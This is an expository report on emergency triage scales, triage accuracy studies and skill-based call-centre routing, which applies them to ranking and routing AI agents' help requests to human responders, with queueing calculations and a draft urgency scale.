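About 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the current (fifth) version as four decisions that a nurse makes in a fixed order.

The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. If so, the nurse assigns level 1 and stops there. Tests don't count as interventions, so a stroke patient who needs an urgent brain scan isn't level 1 for that reason alone. A patient who will soon go home can still be level 1. For example, someone unconscious from low blood sugar may leave the same day but needs sugar immediately.

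Second, the nurse assesses risk and assigns level 2 to a patient who could easily get worse, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. Nurses find this decision difficult, and the handbook cites research in which they got it right only about 43% of the time.

For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the patient will need before leaving the department. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and an X-ray count as two, and crutches or tablets don't count. Someone with a twisted ankle who needs an X-ray and crutches is therefore level 4.

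Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. If an adult's heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, or blood oxygen is below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the patient's triage level. This catches some patients who describe a mild complaint but are sicker than they look.

The resource count would be a poor model for ranking agents' requests. Among stable patients, it ranks those who need the most work highest, whereas the c-mu rule puts quick requests first when delay is equally harmful for all of them. Patients who need many tests are often sicker, but taking an hour to answer doesn't make a help request more urgent. Many emergency departments also treat levels 4 and 5 in a separate fast-track area.

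Version 5 also removed a question that had tied the triage level to crowding. *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) described a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". In crowded departments, nurses had begun to choose levels according to how many beds were free, and colleagues sometimes pressed them to downgrade patients. The Emergency Nurses Association now tells nurses to record the patient's actual risk, even if a level 2 patient will have to wait. Otherwise the records would undercount urgent patients when the department was too full to treat them.

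### Scales with target times

The Manchester Triage System and the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale both set a time within which a physician should see patients at each level, while the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) ranks patients without setting one.

A nurse using the Manchester system picks one of about fifty flowcharts based on the patient's main complaint, such as chest pain or headache. The flowchart lists signs to check, starting with the most serious, and the first one the nurse can't rule out sets the urgency level. Canadian nurses also start from a standard list of complaints, then adjust the level for findings such as blood pressure, breathing and pain.

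| Level | Manchester target | Canadian target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately | Immediately |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The Canadian scale also sets how often staff should reassess people in the waiting room, from every 15 minutes at level 2 to every two hours at level 5. A patient who gets worse without telling anyone therefore has a chance of moving up.

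Target times let staff see which patients are overdue, whereas under the ESI, a level 3 patient who has waited five hours has the same label as one who has just arrived. But targets don't add capacity, so a department that misses them every day still needs a rule for choosing among overdue patients, such as giving patients credit for time waited.

It isn't clear which scale ranks patients best. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a study in which the hospital death rate among patients in the least urgent class was 0.8% with the ESI, 6.3% with the Manchester system and 12.4% with a Dutch scale. The researchers suggested that the ESI may be better at avoiding undertriage, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a review that proposes a new system, found no clear winner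 among the main five-level scales. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 87%, and they were least precise at levels 3 and 4.

### Ranking by telephone

Ambulance call handlers have to rank patients they can't see. In England they read questions from a script, and the answers lead to a code that determines the response. Before the main script, they ask a few standard questions to identify immediately life-threatening cases so that help can leave sooner.

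England sorts ambulance calls into four main categories, plus a fifth that staff expect to settle by phone. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) sets the standards, and NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) gives the times for July 2026:

| Category | Standard | Mean, July 2026 | Nine in ten within, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | Mean of 7 minutes, nine in ten within 15 | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |
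| 2, emergency | Mean of 18 minutes, nine in ten within 40 | 30 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 3, urgent | Nine in ten within 2 hours | 1 hour 51 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 4, less urgent | Nine in ten within 3 hours | 2 hours 25 minutes | 5 hours 37 minutes |

The ranking works in that the most urgent patients wait least. But ambulance services have not met the seven-minute average target for Category 1 since April 2021, and Category 2 patients wait far longer than the standard allows. NHS England has temporarily relaxed the Category 2 target to 30 minutes, according to NHS Providers, which represents ambulance services and hospitals.

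A call handler can give the right rank without knowing what is wrong. *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke* (McClelland and Burrow, 2021) covers a month of suspected strokes in the North East of England. Handlers used the script's code for a recent stroke in only about half of the 259 cases that hospitals later confirmed. But 91% of the patients with confirmed strokes got a Category 1 or 2 response, because other answers had revealed a serious problem. Only one in eight patients given the stroke code had a confirmed stroke, though the hospital audit may have missed some.

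A triage system for agents could take the same approach. It needs to determine how soon harm will occur, and can often do so without diagnosing the fault. For example, a report that "customers are paying twice" justifies an urgent rank even if nobody knows why it is happening.

### A second look at a broad category

Category 2 has become so large that it does little to rank calls. It covered half of England's ambulance incidents in February 2026 (372,001 of 737,526), compared with 10% for Category 1. *Defining a threshold* (Scott, Pakpahan and colleagues, 2023) found an even larger share, about 58%, at one ambulance service that used a different script. Heart attacks and strokes share the category with burns and severe headaches. If dispatchers took the oldest Category 2 call first, a stroke patient could wait behind many people who turned out not to need an ambulance.

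England addresses this by having a clinician review some of these calls. According to SECAmb's *FOI 231034 Training Slides* (2025), which cover one regional service, a national expert group decides which combinations of symptoms are suitable for review, and all other calls go straight to dispatch. Under NHS England's rules, a suitable call stays out of dispatch for up to five minutes while a clinical "navigator" decides whether it needs a fuller review. If it does, it can wait another ten minutes for a clinician to ring back. When that time runs out, the call automatically returns to its original place in the dispatch queue.

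Returning the call to its place in the queue limits the delay the review can cause. A patient who would have waited 30 minutes for an ambulance anyway waits no longer if the clinician doesn't ring during the first 15. The review can still cause delay if an ambulance is free sooner. Under extreme pressure, services may extend the two holds to 10 and 30 minutes, although nine in ten Category 2 patients should have an ambulance within 40 minutes.

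The Independent reported that in trials in London and the West Midlands, clinicians advised nearly half of the people they rang back to use something other than an ambulance. HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* reports a smaller overall effect, a 4% reduction in journeys, with no adverse incidents. About 40% of Category 2 calls were suitable for review, so if clinicians had reached all of those callers and diverted nearly half, they would have diverted close to a fifth of all Category 2 calls. The 4% may be a share of something other than Category 2 calls, but officials also told HSJ that services could save more journeys if they assigned more clinicians to the reviews.

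The safety evidence is thin for a scheme of this size. A pilot can easily miss rare harm. In *Ambulance Services*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Karin Smyth (2025) said the government had not assessed the merits of rolling out the two pilots nationally. Policy has nevertheless continued in the same direction. The *Ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) calls for services to expand remote clinical review so that ambulances can reach the sickest patients faster. Clinicians closed 19.8% of all incidents by phone in July 2026, the second-highest share on record.

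An ambulance service could game its response times by sending a single paramedic by car to stop the clock, even when the patient needs an ambulance to get to the hospital. Under NHS England's rules for Categories 2 to 4, the clock therefore keeps running for a patient who needs transport until a vehicle that can take them arrives. A help-request queue needs a similar rule, so that an automatic message saying somebody is looking into the problem doesn't count as an answer if the agent still can't proceed.

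### How often nurses get the level wrong

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, the largest study of triage mistakes, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that nurses chose the wrong triage level in 32.2% of visits, rating 28.9% too urgent (overtriage) and 3.3% not urgent enough (undertriage).

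These percentages depend on what counts as correct. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on treatments that would show how ill a patient had been. The most serious group included putting a patient on a ventilator or admitting them to intensive care within an hour of arrival. The second group included the same measures taken later in the visit, along with certain critical drugs. A computer then searched the medical records for these treatments and counted the resources each patient had used.

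Level 3 patients counted as undertriaged if they received any treatment from the two groups, and level 2 patients did if they received one from the most serious group. Patients in either level counted as overtriaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resources. Clinicians checked 200 visits by hand and agreed with the computer on 96% of them.

This method relies on information the nurses didn't have. If a nurse suspects a heart problem and a single test rules it out, the patient counts as overtriaged, although the nurse may have been right to worry. Sax and colleagues therefore also did a separate count of only the more meaningful errors, and found that nurses overtriaged about 7% of patients and undertriaged about 1%.

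Even so, nurses ranked many critically ill patients too low. Of the patients who received a treatment from either of the two groups, nurses put only 65.9% in level 1 or 2, which is the scale's sensitivity. They kept 83.4% of the other patients out of those levels, which is its specificity. The overall undertriage rate is low because critically ill patients are rare. The published figures imply that they made up about 3% of all visits and only about one in nine patients in the top two levels.

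Nurses undertriaged 61% of patients who needed lifesaving treatment within an hour, but they put most of these patients in level 2, where they would still have been near the front of the queue. About 14% were in level 3 or below.

The scale also did little to separate patients of middling urgency, because nurses put 61.4% of all patients in level 3. Most of the simulation models that Furian and colleagues reviewed order patients strictly by level and then by arrival time. A department that worked this way would see most of its patients in order of arrival within level 3.

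Some errors followed patterns that a computer could have flagged. Patients taking insulin or a related diabetes drug were 30% more likely to be undertriaged. Treatment for low blood sugar accounted for about half of the level 3 cases that nurses had undertriaged because of a critical drug. The drugs were already in the patients' records. Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be undertriaged after adjustment for other differences, so triage that relies on quick judgment can be unfair as well as inaccurate.

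Other studies give different rates. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) compared the levels nurses assigned at a Brazilian hospital with those physicians assigned at the end of the visit. After grouping the levels into three tiers, the researchers found errors in 17% of 96,071 visits, with undertriage and overtriage about equally common. Undertriaged patients were more likely to need admission or emergency procedures than others with the same initial level, so the nurses had underestimated their needs. In California, however, overtriage was nearly nine times as common as undertriage, which suggests that the balance between the two depends heavily on how researchers define a correct level.

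*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies with 510,777 patients. Of the patients who later died or needed intensive care, nurses had ranked about 82% as urgent. Specificity was about 70% for death and 82% for intensive care. Sensitivity for death ranged from 46% to 100% across the studies, so an average from other hospitals is a poor guide to any one department.

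The California study tested version 4 of the ESI, so it can't show whether version 5 reduces these errors. New rules may also lose their effect over time. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 281,268 injured patients, undertriage fell by 15.2% as soon as a regional trauma system introduced new rules for ambulance crews. Undertriage then rose by 2.4% a year for five years, which would undo most of the improvement.

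### Ranking by machine

A computer can apply the same rule to every case and use facts that a busy nurse would overlook. Sax and colleagues cite an electronic triage system that distinguished among patients in the middle levels better than ESI version 4 did and identified more of those who needed admission.

Using a model to rank patients still means trading undertriage against overtriage. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* (2026) applied a Swedish model for judging injuries at the scene to Norwegian trauma records. In practice, undertriage had been 56.0% and overtriage 30.6%. With the model's threshold set to catch nearly all serious injuries, undertriage would have fallen to 5.0%, but overtriage would have risen to 61.0%. A more moderate threshold would have given 16.8% undertriage and 35.0% overtriage.

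The moderate threshold looks like a good choice, since it removes most of the undertriage with a small rise in false alarms. Removing the last 12 percentage points of undertriage increases false alarms much more. These results come from running the model on old records, so they leave out how ambulance crews would react to its advice. Crews who see many false alarms may start to ignore it.

Some employees at Anthropic use one agent to triage other agents' requests. Organizations that do this face the same choice of threshold. The harm from each kind of error depends on the queue as well as on the cases.

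### What mistakes cost in the running example

Suppose the pool of 26 responders ranks requests about as accurately as the California nurses ranked patients, with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 83%. Nobody knows whether this is realistic for agents' requests, but it gives an idea of the effect of ranking errors.

Of the 30 truly urgent requests an hour, about 20 get an urgent label. So do 17% of the 270 routine ones, or 46. The top class now contains 66 requests an hour instead of 30, and more than two-thirds of them are routine. By the priority formula, requests in the top class wait 11 seconds and the rest wait 5 minutes. The mean wait for a truly urgent request is therefore

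0.66 × 11 seconds + 0.34 × 298 seconds = 109 seconds

Even poor triage cuts the average urgent wait by more than half, from 3.9 minutes without any ranking to 1.8 minutes. If every label were right, the wait would be 10 seconds. The 1.8-minute average combines two groups with very different waits. Two-thirds of urgent requests get an answer almost immediately, while the other third, ten an hour, get the wrong label and wait longer than they would in an unranked queue.

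Nearly all the damage comes from undertriage. If the pool recognized every urgent request but still ranked 17% of routine ones too high, urgent requests would wait 12 seconds. This makes it worth accepting many false alarms to catch more urgent requests:

| Urgent requests recognized | Routine requests ranked urgent | Mean wait of all urgent requests | Mean wait of missed urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
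| 100% | 0% | 10 seconds | None missed |
| 66% | 17% | 1.8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 82% | 30% | 1.3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 61% | 53 seconds | 10 minutes |

As the top priority class grows, the few urgent requests outside it wait longer. If harm grows steeply with waiting time, a ten-minute wait for one in twenty urgent requests may do more harm than a five-minute wait for one in three.

False alarms also become dangerous during a surge. If requests double to 600 an hour with the same mix, 386 an hour go into the top class at the rates in the last row of the table. The pool can answer only 312, so even correctly labeled urgent requests face a growing backlog. With the California figures, the top class gets 131 requests an hour, which wait about 20 seconds, but the urgent requests outside it wait in a much larger backlog. A pool that expects surges could therefore use a stricter threshold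 during them, or have somebody review the top class, as England does with Category 2.

Either kind of mistake hurts a small team more. If one responder gets ten requests an hour and one of them is urgent, an urgent request waits 4.5 minutes with perfect labels and almost 14 minutes with the California error rates.

Human triage also takes up responders' time. If someone spent 15 seconds checking each of the 234 requests an hour labeled routine in the first ranking, the checks would fill almost a whole responder's time. The pool of 26 has only one responder to spare, so its backlog would barely stabilize. A pool of 30 would have enough spare time for the checks. Software can do the first ranking without using responders' time, which leaves people free to check the cases that are hardest for it to rank.

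### A draft scale for agents' requests

A scale for help requests could use short questions in a fixed order, as the ESI does. The version below is untested. An organization would have to set its own time limits and define "serious" harm in advance, for example as any injury or a loss of more than \$1,000.

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm is already growing, and pausing the agent won't stop it | A payment system is charging every customer twice |
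| 2 | Serious harm will start within 15 minutes even if the agent pauses | A bank can recall a mistaken transfer for only five more minutes |
| 3 | Waiting will cost something today | An airline seat hold is about to expire, or an agent with no other work needs a password |
| 4 | Waiting will cost nothing today | An agent asks whether to delete an archive in three weeks |

Whoever ranks the request starts at the top level and stops at the first one that fits. They first ask whether the agent can pause safely, because pausing often removes the urgency. For example, an agent about to publish a checkout page with an uncertain discount rule can leave the page unpublished, which moves its request from level 2 to level 3 or 4.

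A request needs a separate mark if nobody could undo the effects of a wrong answer, because irreversibility concerns stakes more than urgency. A marked request keeps its level but gets an earlier deadline and goes to someone qualified to decide. The question about the archive would be level 4 with this mark.

The equivalent of the vital-signs check is a set of measurements that software can read directly, such as how fast an agent is spending money, how many customers a fault affects and how many other agents are waiting for the same answer. If any of them exceeds its limit, the request should get a second look. The request should also be rated again on the scale whenever one of these measurements changes, as English call handlers can change a patient's category until an ambulance arrives.

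Most requests would probably fall into levels 3 and 4, much as most patients fall into the ESI's level 3. Within those levels, responders could use the c-mu rule, since rough estimates of handling time and the harm from delay are good enough for less serious requests.

To test the scale, an organization could take old requests whose outcomes it knows and have people or a triage agent rank them using only the information available at the time. A random sample would need to be large. If 10% of requests are urgent, a sample of 200 contains only about 20 urgent ones, and a measured sensitivity of 66% could be off by 20 percentage points. Choosing the sample to include 100 urgent requests would cut the margin of error to about nine points. Two people should also rank each request separately, because if they often disagree, the questions are too vague.

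### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Rating need separately from crowding matters as much for agents' requests as for patients. A request about double charging is level 1 whether two responders are free or none, and the number of level 1 requests helps in deciding when to call in more people. Focusing on not missing urgent cases also makes sense in both settings, at least until false alarms fill level 1.

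A nurse can take a patient's pulse, but a responder often has only the agent's account of the problem. If the agent has misunderstood the situation, the ranking will be based on that mistake. The directly measured signals are therefore more important for agents than the vital signs checked in the fourth ESI decision are for patients, and the system should collect them without relying on what the agent writes.

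In an emergency department, the person waiting is usually the one at risk. When an AI agent asks for help, the people at risk may be customers who don't know the request exists. They can't tell anyone that the problem is getting worse, so a scale based only on the agent's progress would miss the harm to them. It could rank a harmless idle agent above one that is working normally but damaging thousands of accounts.

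Triage also treats patients as separate cases. Each person with chest pain needs an examination, but if the same expired password locks out 120 agents, a single fix is enough. A scale that ranks each request separately could put all 120 in level 3, even though fixing the password would free more agents than answering any other request in the queue. Software should first group requests with a common cause, then rank each group by the total harm that delay would cause.

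Finally, hospitals know far more about how their cases develop than an organization that has just deployed agents. Physicians can say which symptoms often precede a heart attack because they have seen many patients with each one. The organization has no such record, and a new model or tool may change the kinds of mistakes its agents make. Its first ranking scale will be largely guesswork. It should therefore record the outcomes of low-ranked requests as well as high-ranked ones, so that it can find urgent requests it ranked too low.

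## Sending a request to someone with the right skills

Skill-based routing sends each request to a responder trained for its type. The system has to choose a responder when a request arrives and several qualified people are free, and choose a request when a responder becomes free and several suitable requests are waiting. These decisions are linked, because a security expert who takes a password question may be busy when the next security question arrives.

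Choosing who should receive a request is difficult even when the organization knows who can answer what, and how quickly. Gans and colleagues found that skill-based routing software had advanced well beyond anyone's understanding of how best to use it.

### Layouts and the load they can carry

Gans and colleagues give the example of a company that supports a product in every major European language. It could hire only people who speak all of them, if it can find and afford such people. It could also keep a separate group for each language, or record which languages each person speaks and send calls accordingly.

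The table shows the main layouts for two types of request. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of responders in two groups, and a₁ and a₂ are the offered loads of the types they specialize in. In the middle row, group 2 takes k times as long as group 1 to answer a type 1 request.

| Layout | Who answers what | The queues can settle if |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | Each group answers only its own type | a₁ < N₁ and a₂ < N₂ |
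| Specialists beside generalists | Group 1 answers type 1, group 2 answers both | a₂ < N₂ and a₁ < N₁ + (N₂ − a₂)/k |
| Full cross-training | Everyone answers both types equally fast | a₁ + a₂ < N₁ + N₂ |

In the middle layout, group 2 needs a₂ people for its own requests. The remaining N₂ − a₂ can help with type 1 requests, but if they take twice as long as specialists, they do the work of only half as many.

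These conditions describe what a layout can handle under a good routing rule. A bad rule can fail at a lower load. Garnett and Mandelbaum (2000) show this in *An Introduction to Skills-Based Routing and its Operational Complexities* with a help desk staffed by two people. At full traffic, the desk gets 1.3 questions a minute about a core product and 0.4 about another. Each person takes a minute on average to answer a question about their own product. The second person can also answer questions about the core product but needs two minutes for each.

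With separate lines, the core queue grows without limit once traffic passes 77% of the full level. At two-thirds of full traffic, core customers wait six and a half minutes, while the second person is busy only 27% of the time. If the second person helps with core customers, the pair can in principle handle any traffic up to the full level.

In the simulations, however, if core questions always came first, the second person's own queue grew without limit once traffic reached about 90% of full traffic. At 85%, the second person was almost constantly busy, mostly with core questions, while the core expert was idle more than a fifth of the time. The second person was taking questions that the expert would have been free to answer a moment later, in half the time.

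The remedy is to let the second person help only when the core queue reaches a certain length. At 95% of full traffic, a threshold of four waiting questions was enough to keep both queues stable. Bell and Williams proved that a threshold rule is close to the best possible for this layout when both people are nearly fully busy. The right threshold depends on the load and rises as the second person gets more questions of their own.

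Slow help can do harm even with plenty of capacity. When traffic was light and the helper took ten times as long as the expert, core customers spent less time at the help desk overall if the helper stepped in less often. Large groups need a threshold less. *Skills-Based Routing and its Operational Complexities* recommends that a large, well-staffed pool with one type of request use everyone and give each request to the fastest available person.

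### Rules for matching requests and responders

Call centers most often use fixed preference lists. Each type of call has an ordered list of employee groups and goes to the first group with somebody free. Each group also ranks the call types, and an employee who becomes free takes a waiting call of the highest-ranked type. Sisselman and Whitt's *Value-Based Routing and Preference-Based Routing in Customer Contact Centers* instead gives each pairing of caller and employee a value, which can depend partly on how much the employee likes that kind of work.

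Fixed lists are easy to understand, but they can fail in the same way as the overeager helper. Gans and colleagues cite a proof by Alexander Stolyar for a case where two groups share one of three request types. He showed that any fixed order of priority will, under some conditions, let a queue grow without limit even though another rule would keep every queue stable.

A good list saves generalists for the requests that only they can answer. Suppose ten responders are free and all of them can answer password questions, but only two also know security. A password question should go to one of the other eight, which delays nobody and leaves both security people available. Keeping a security person idle while password questions wait is a stronger measure, and it can add long delays in a busy pool.

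Another approach sets a target share of the total queue for each type of request. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) includes the best-known version, by Gurvich and Whitt, in its review of routing rules. When a responder becomes free, they take the oldest request from whichever queue they can handle that is furthest above its target. A new request goes to the qualified group whose share of all idle responders is furthest above that group's target.

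Suppose the target shares of the queue are 5% for security, 35% for pricing and 60% for general questions. With 40 requests waiting, the targets are 2, 14 and 24. If the actual numbers are 5, 12 and 23, a responder who knows security takes a security question. A colleague who doesn't know security takes a general question, because that group is one below its target, while pricing is two below. By Little's law, these targets also control waiting times. If security questions make up 10% of arrivals but 5% of the queue, they wait half as long as the average request.

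Under Mandelbaum and Stolyar's version of the generalized c-mu rule, responder j takes the oldest request of the type i with the largest value of

c_i(t_i) × μ_ij

where c_i(t_i) is the cost of one more minute's delay after a wait of t_i, and μ_ij is responder j's own handling rate for that type.

For example, a security specialist might need 5 minutes for a security question and 10 for a pricing question, while a generalist needs 12 and 6. If delay costs \$1 a minute for either question, the specialist's scores are 0.20 for security and 0.10 for pricing, and the generalist's are 0.08 and 0.17, so each takes the question they can answer faster. The generalist switches to the security question only when delaying it costs more than twice as much per minute as delaying the pricing question.

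The proof that this rule works well near full capacity assumes that skills overlap enough for the whole staff to work like one pool. It also assumes that the harm from one more minute of waiting starts at zero and grows with the wait, so it doesn't cover cases where every minute does the same harm. Near full capacity, almost every request has to wait, so the choice among free responders hardly matters. But in the pool of 30, somebody is free when three-quarters of requests arrive, and the proof doesn't show which free responder should take them.

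More elaborate rules can do better. Ata and Kaşıkaralar used neural networks to compute a routing rule for a model of a large American bank's call center, with 26 classes of call and nine groups of staff. Their rule beat the best simple rule they could find in all three test problems. But such a model requires speeds, arrival rates and transfer rates for dozens of pairings, and a new deployment would not have that data.

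### Why two skills are often enough

Training everyone in everything is expensive and usually unnecessary. *Cross-training with Imperfect training Schemes* (2013) credits Jordan and Graves with showing in 1995 that moderate flexibility can bring almost all the benefits of full flexibility. They studied factories that can each make several products and found that the most effective arrangement was a chain, in which each factory makes two products and the overlaps link all the factories and products in one loop.

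The same idea works for the five teams of six responders, each with an offered load of 5. Suppose finance people learn legal questions, legal people learn sales, sales people learn security, security people learn engineering and engineers learn finance. If the finance load jumps from 5 to 8, six finance people can't keep up alone, and only the engineers can help them directly. But the engineers can pass some of their own work to the security team, which can pass some of its work to sales, and so on:

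| Team | Own load | Passed on | Taken over | Final load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 8 | 2.4 to engineering | None | 5.6 |
| Engineering | 5 | 1.8 to security | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Security | 5 | 1.2 to sales | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Sales | 5 | 0.6 to legal | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Legal | 5 | None | 0.6 | 5.6 |

If finance people and engineers had learned only each other's fields, those twelve people would face a load of 13 and the backlog would grow. Each person would have as many skills as in a chain, but the other teams could not use their spare time to help. Even a chain could not handle a finance load of 13 with every other team idle, because only twelve people know finance.

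In *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing* (2005), Wallace and Whitt simulated call centers where each person had two skills. They report that these centers performed almost as well as ones where everyone had every skill, and could manage with nearly the same number of staff.

Mazzuchi and Wallace (2004) describe a related test in more detail in *Analyzing Skill-Based Routing Call Centers Using Discrete-Event Simulation and Design Experiment*. It had 60 staff in four groups of 15, one group for each type of call, and calls lasted ten minutes on average. The volume of each type was set at one of three levels, from light load to overload, and everyone had the same number of skills, from one to four, which made 324 combinations. When everyone had two skills, five people in each group could also handle each of the other three types. Each call went to whoever had been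 idle longest among the free people best qualified for it.

Staff with two skills each did almost as well as staff with four at every load and on every measure, including waits and the share of callers who got a busy signal. The potential gain from pooling staff was large. At the middle load of 54, the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of four minutes if the 60 staff are split into four separate groups and 32 seconds if they work as one pool. Waits in the simulation were shorter because only ten callers could wait at once.

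Both studies assume that people are equally fast at everything they know. They also distribute second skills among people in suitable combinations, which may not happen if people choose their own training. *Cross-training with Imperfect training Schemes* cites later work in which very uneven workloads required much more cross-training before performance improved significantly.

Training everyone in a second skill may be unnecessary. *Mathematical Models and Solution Approach for Staff Scheduling with Cross-Training* used data from a company whose call center needed nine skills. Giving 30% to 40% of the staff two skills each improved performance considerably, and the estimated savings in staffing costs were 4% to 9%. In a pool of 30 responders, that would mean training 9 to 12 people in a second field.

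### A specialist later or a generalist now

Suppose an agent asks whether it can give a supplier's software access to a customer database. The security specialist is busy, but a generalist is free. The specialist would take 5 minutes to answer and gets 2% of such questions wrong, while the generalist would take 12 minutes and gets 10% wrong. Each minute without an answer costs \$2, and a wrong answer costs \$500 on average.

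If the specialist becomes free after w minutes, waiting for them costs

2 × (w + 5) + 0.02 × 500 = 2w + 20 dollars

The generalist costs 2 × 12 + 0.10 × 500 = \$74. The two are equal when w is 27 minutes, so the question should wait for the specialist if the wait will be shorter than that. In general, the break-even wait is

w* = (S_g − S_s) + (e_g − e_s) × L/c

where S_g and S_s are the generalist's and the specialist's handling times, e_g and e_s are their error rates, L is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of a minute's delay. The first part is the time lost because the generalist is slower, here seven minutes. The second part is the cost of the generalist's extra errors, converted into minutes of delay.

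| Cost of a wrong answer | Delay costs \$2 a minute | Delay costs \$20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| \$50 | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| \$500 | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
| \$5,000 | 3.5 hours | 27 minutes |

The break-even wait rises with the stakes and falls with urgency. It doesn't change if both are ten times as high. If the agent in the example had twenty minutes of other work, the break-even wait would rise from 27 minutes to 35.

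The break-even wait depends heavily on the generalist's error rate, which is probably the hardest number to know. It falls to about 15 minutes if the error rate is 5% instead of 10%, and rises to 52 minutes if the error rate is 20%.

Splitting the request helps here too when stakes and urgency are both high. If a suspicious program is already reading customer records, a generalist can cut off its access immediately and leave the remaining question for the specialist.

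### Protecting the specialist's time

The break-even formula treats each question separately, but every question that waits for the specialist also delays the ones behind it. Suppose a single specialist receives ten such questions an hour. The specialist is busy 83% of the time, and the mean wait is 25 minutes. That is just under the break-even wait of 27 minutes, so based on the average, every question should go to the specialist.

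It is much cheaper to look at the queue when each question arrives. If everyone's handling times are exponential and a generalist is always free, the costs of delay and wrong answers are:

| Rule | Share answered by generalists | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every question waits for the specialist | 0% | \$700 |
| A generalist answers if the specialist already has six questions | 8% | \$424 |
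| A generalist answers if the specialist already has three questions | 19% | \$372 |

When the specialist has six questions, including the one in progress, a new question would wait 30 minutes on average, just over the break-even point. The best limit is three, so a question that finds three ahead of it should go to a generalist. That question would wait only 15 minutes for the specialist and would itself be better off doing so, but sending it to a generalist shortens the wait for later questions by enough to outweigh the generalist's errors. These figures don't count the generalists' time, which is about 22 minutes an hour under the best rule, so the limit should be higher if generalists are also scarce.

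Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues (2012), in *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers*, studied the same conflict between speed and accuracy with a financial company's records. They grouped 228 employees by how quickly they handled four types of call and how often they resolved the problem. They then simulated several rules at about 90% utilization:

| Rule | Mean wait | Problems resolved |
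|---|---|---|
| Match by speed | 6 seconds | 85.3% |
| Match by speed times chance of resolving the problem | 4 seconds | 86.6% |
| Assign calls in fixed proportions that maximize resolution | 7.2 minutes | 90.6% |
| Use only the pairings from those proportions, then match by speed times chance of resolving the problem | 32 seconds | 90.0% |

Matching by speed alone didn't give the shortest wait, because callers with unresolved problems rang back and added to the load. Maximizing resolution made callers wait for a particular group while other groups were idle. The last rule excluded poor pairings and stayed flexible about the rest, which achieved most of the improvement in accuracy with a small increase in waiting.

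That combination was less reliable in a smaller simulated call center. When the fastest staff were also the most accurate, it resolved the fewest problems of all the rules. When the fastest staff were the least accurate, callers waited about three minutes on average, compared with about one minute under the rule that multiplied speed by the chance of resolving the problem. An organization would need to test the combination on its own data.

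In the simulations, every caller with an unresolved problem rang back immediately, but an agent that gets a wrong answer may act on it instead of asking again. A rule that counts errors only as repeat calls will therefore undervalue accuracy for agents' questions, especially when the stakes are high.

### Misread requests and transfers

All these rules assume that the system classifies each request correctly. When it doesn't, the first responder spends time finding out that somebody else should answer. In the running example, suppose the system misclassifies 10% of the 300 requests an hour and the first responder needs two minutes to notice each error. This adds an hour of work every hour, which raises the offered load from 25 to 26 and would leave a pool of 26 responders with no spare capacity.

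Ata and Kaşıkaralar examined 4.4 million contacts at the American bank in 2002. Only 2.6% needed a second employee, though the share ranged from 0.7% to 8% depending on the type of call. *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data* (2025) found that about 3% of customers dealt with more than one employee within a month, though some had called more than once. Transfers can be far more common. At a comparable bank whose data Ata and Kaşıkaralar cite, individual employees transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of calls of the same type.

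A request sometimes needs a transfer even when the system classified it correctly, because the first employee answers one question and uncovers another. For example, an agent's question about a discount may depend on a contract that only a lawyer can interpret. The request should then keep its original arrival time so that it doesn't go to the back of another queue. The first responder's notes should go with it, since second conversations at the bank generally took longer than first conversations about the same type of problem.

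Models also need a value for a good match, which often nobody has measured. Ata and Kaşıkaralar treated the group that handled most calls of a type as its specialists. They assumed that an answer from any other group was worth 10% to 30% less, depending on how many of those calls it handled. This is a reasonable starting point, but the group that gets the most calls may just be the largest, so an organization that copied this method could mistake the way it already assigns calls for evidence of skill.

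### Skills that fade without practice

Most routing models treat skills as permanent, but people can forget what they rarely use. Skill-based routing may make this worse by sending most questions to people who are already good at them. In Garnett and Mandelbaum's simulations, the second person answered hardly any core questions when traffic was light and many more when it was heavy. A real helper in that position would get little practice on ordinary days and then need the skill during a surge, when nobody has time to check their work.

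The remedy is to give generalists some specialist questions even when the specialist is free, preferably ones with low stakes. With the earlier speeds and error rates, a question that costs \$2 a minute to delay and \$50 to get wrong costs \$18 more if a generalist answers it, \$14 for the seven extra minutes and \$4 for the higher error rate. At one such question a day, \$18 would be a small amount to pay for having a second person who can answer security questions when the specialist is ill. The specialist should review the answers afterward, when the queue is short, or the generalist may keep making the same mistake.

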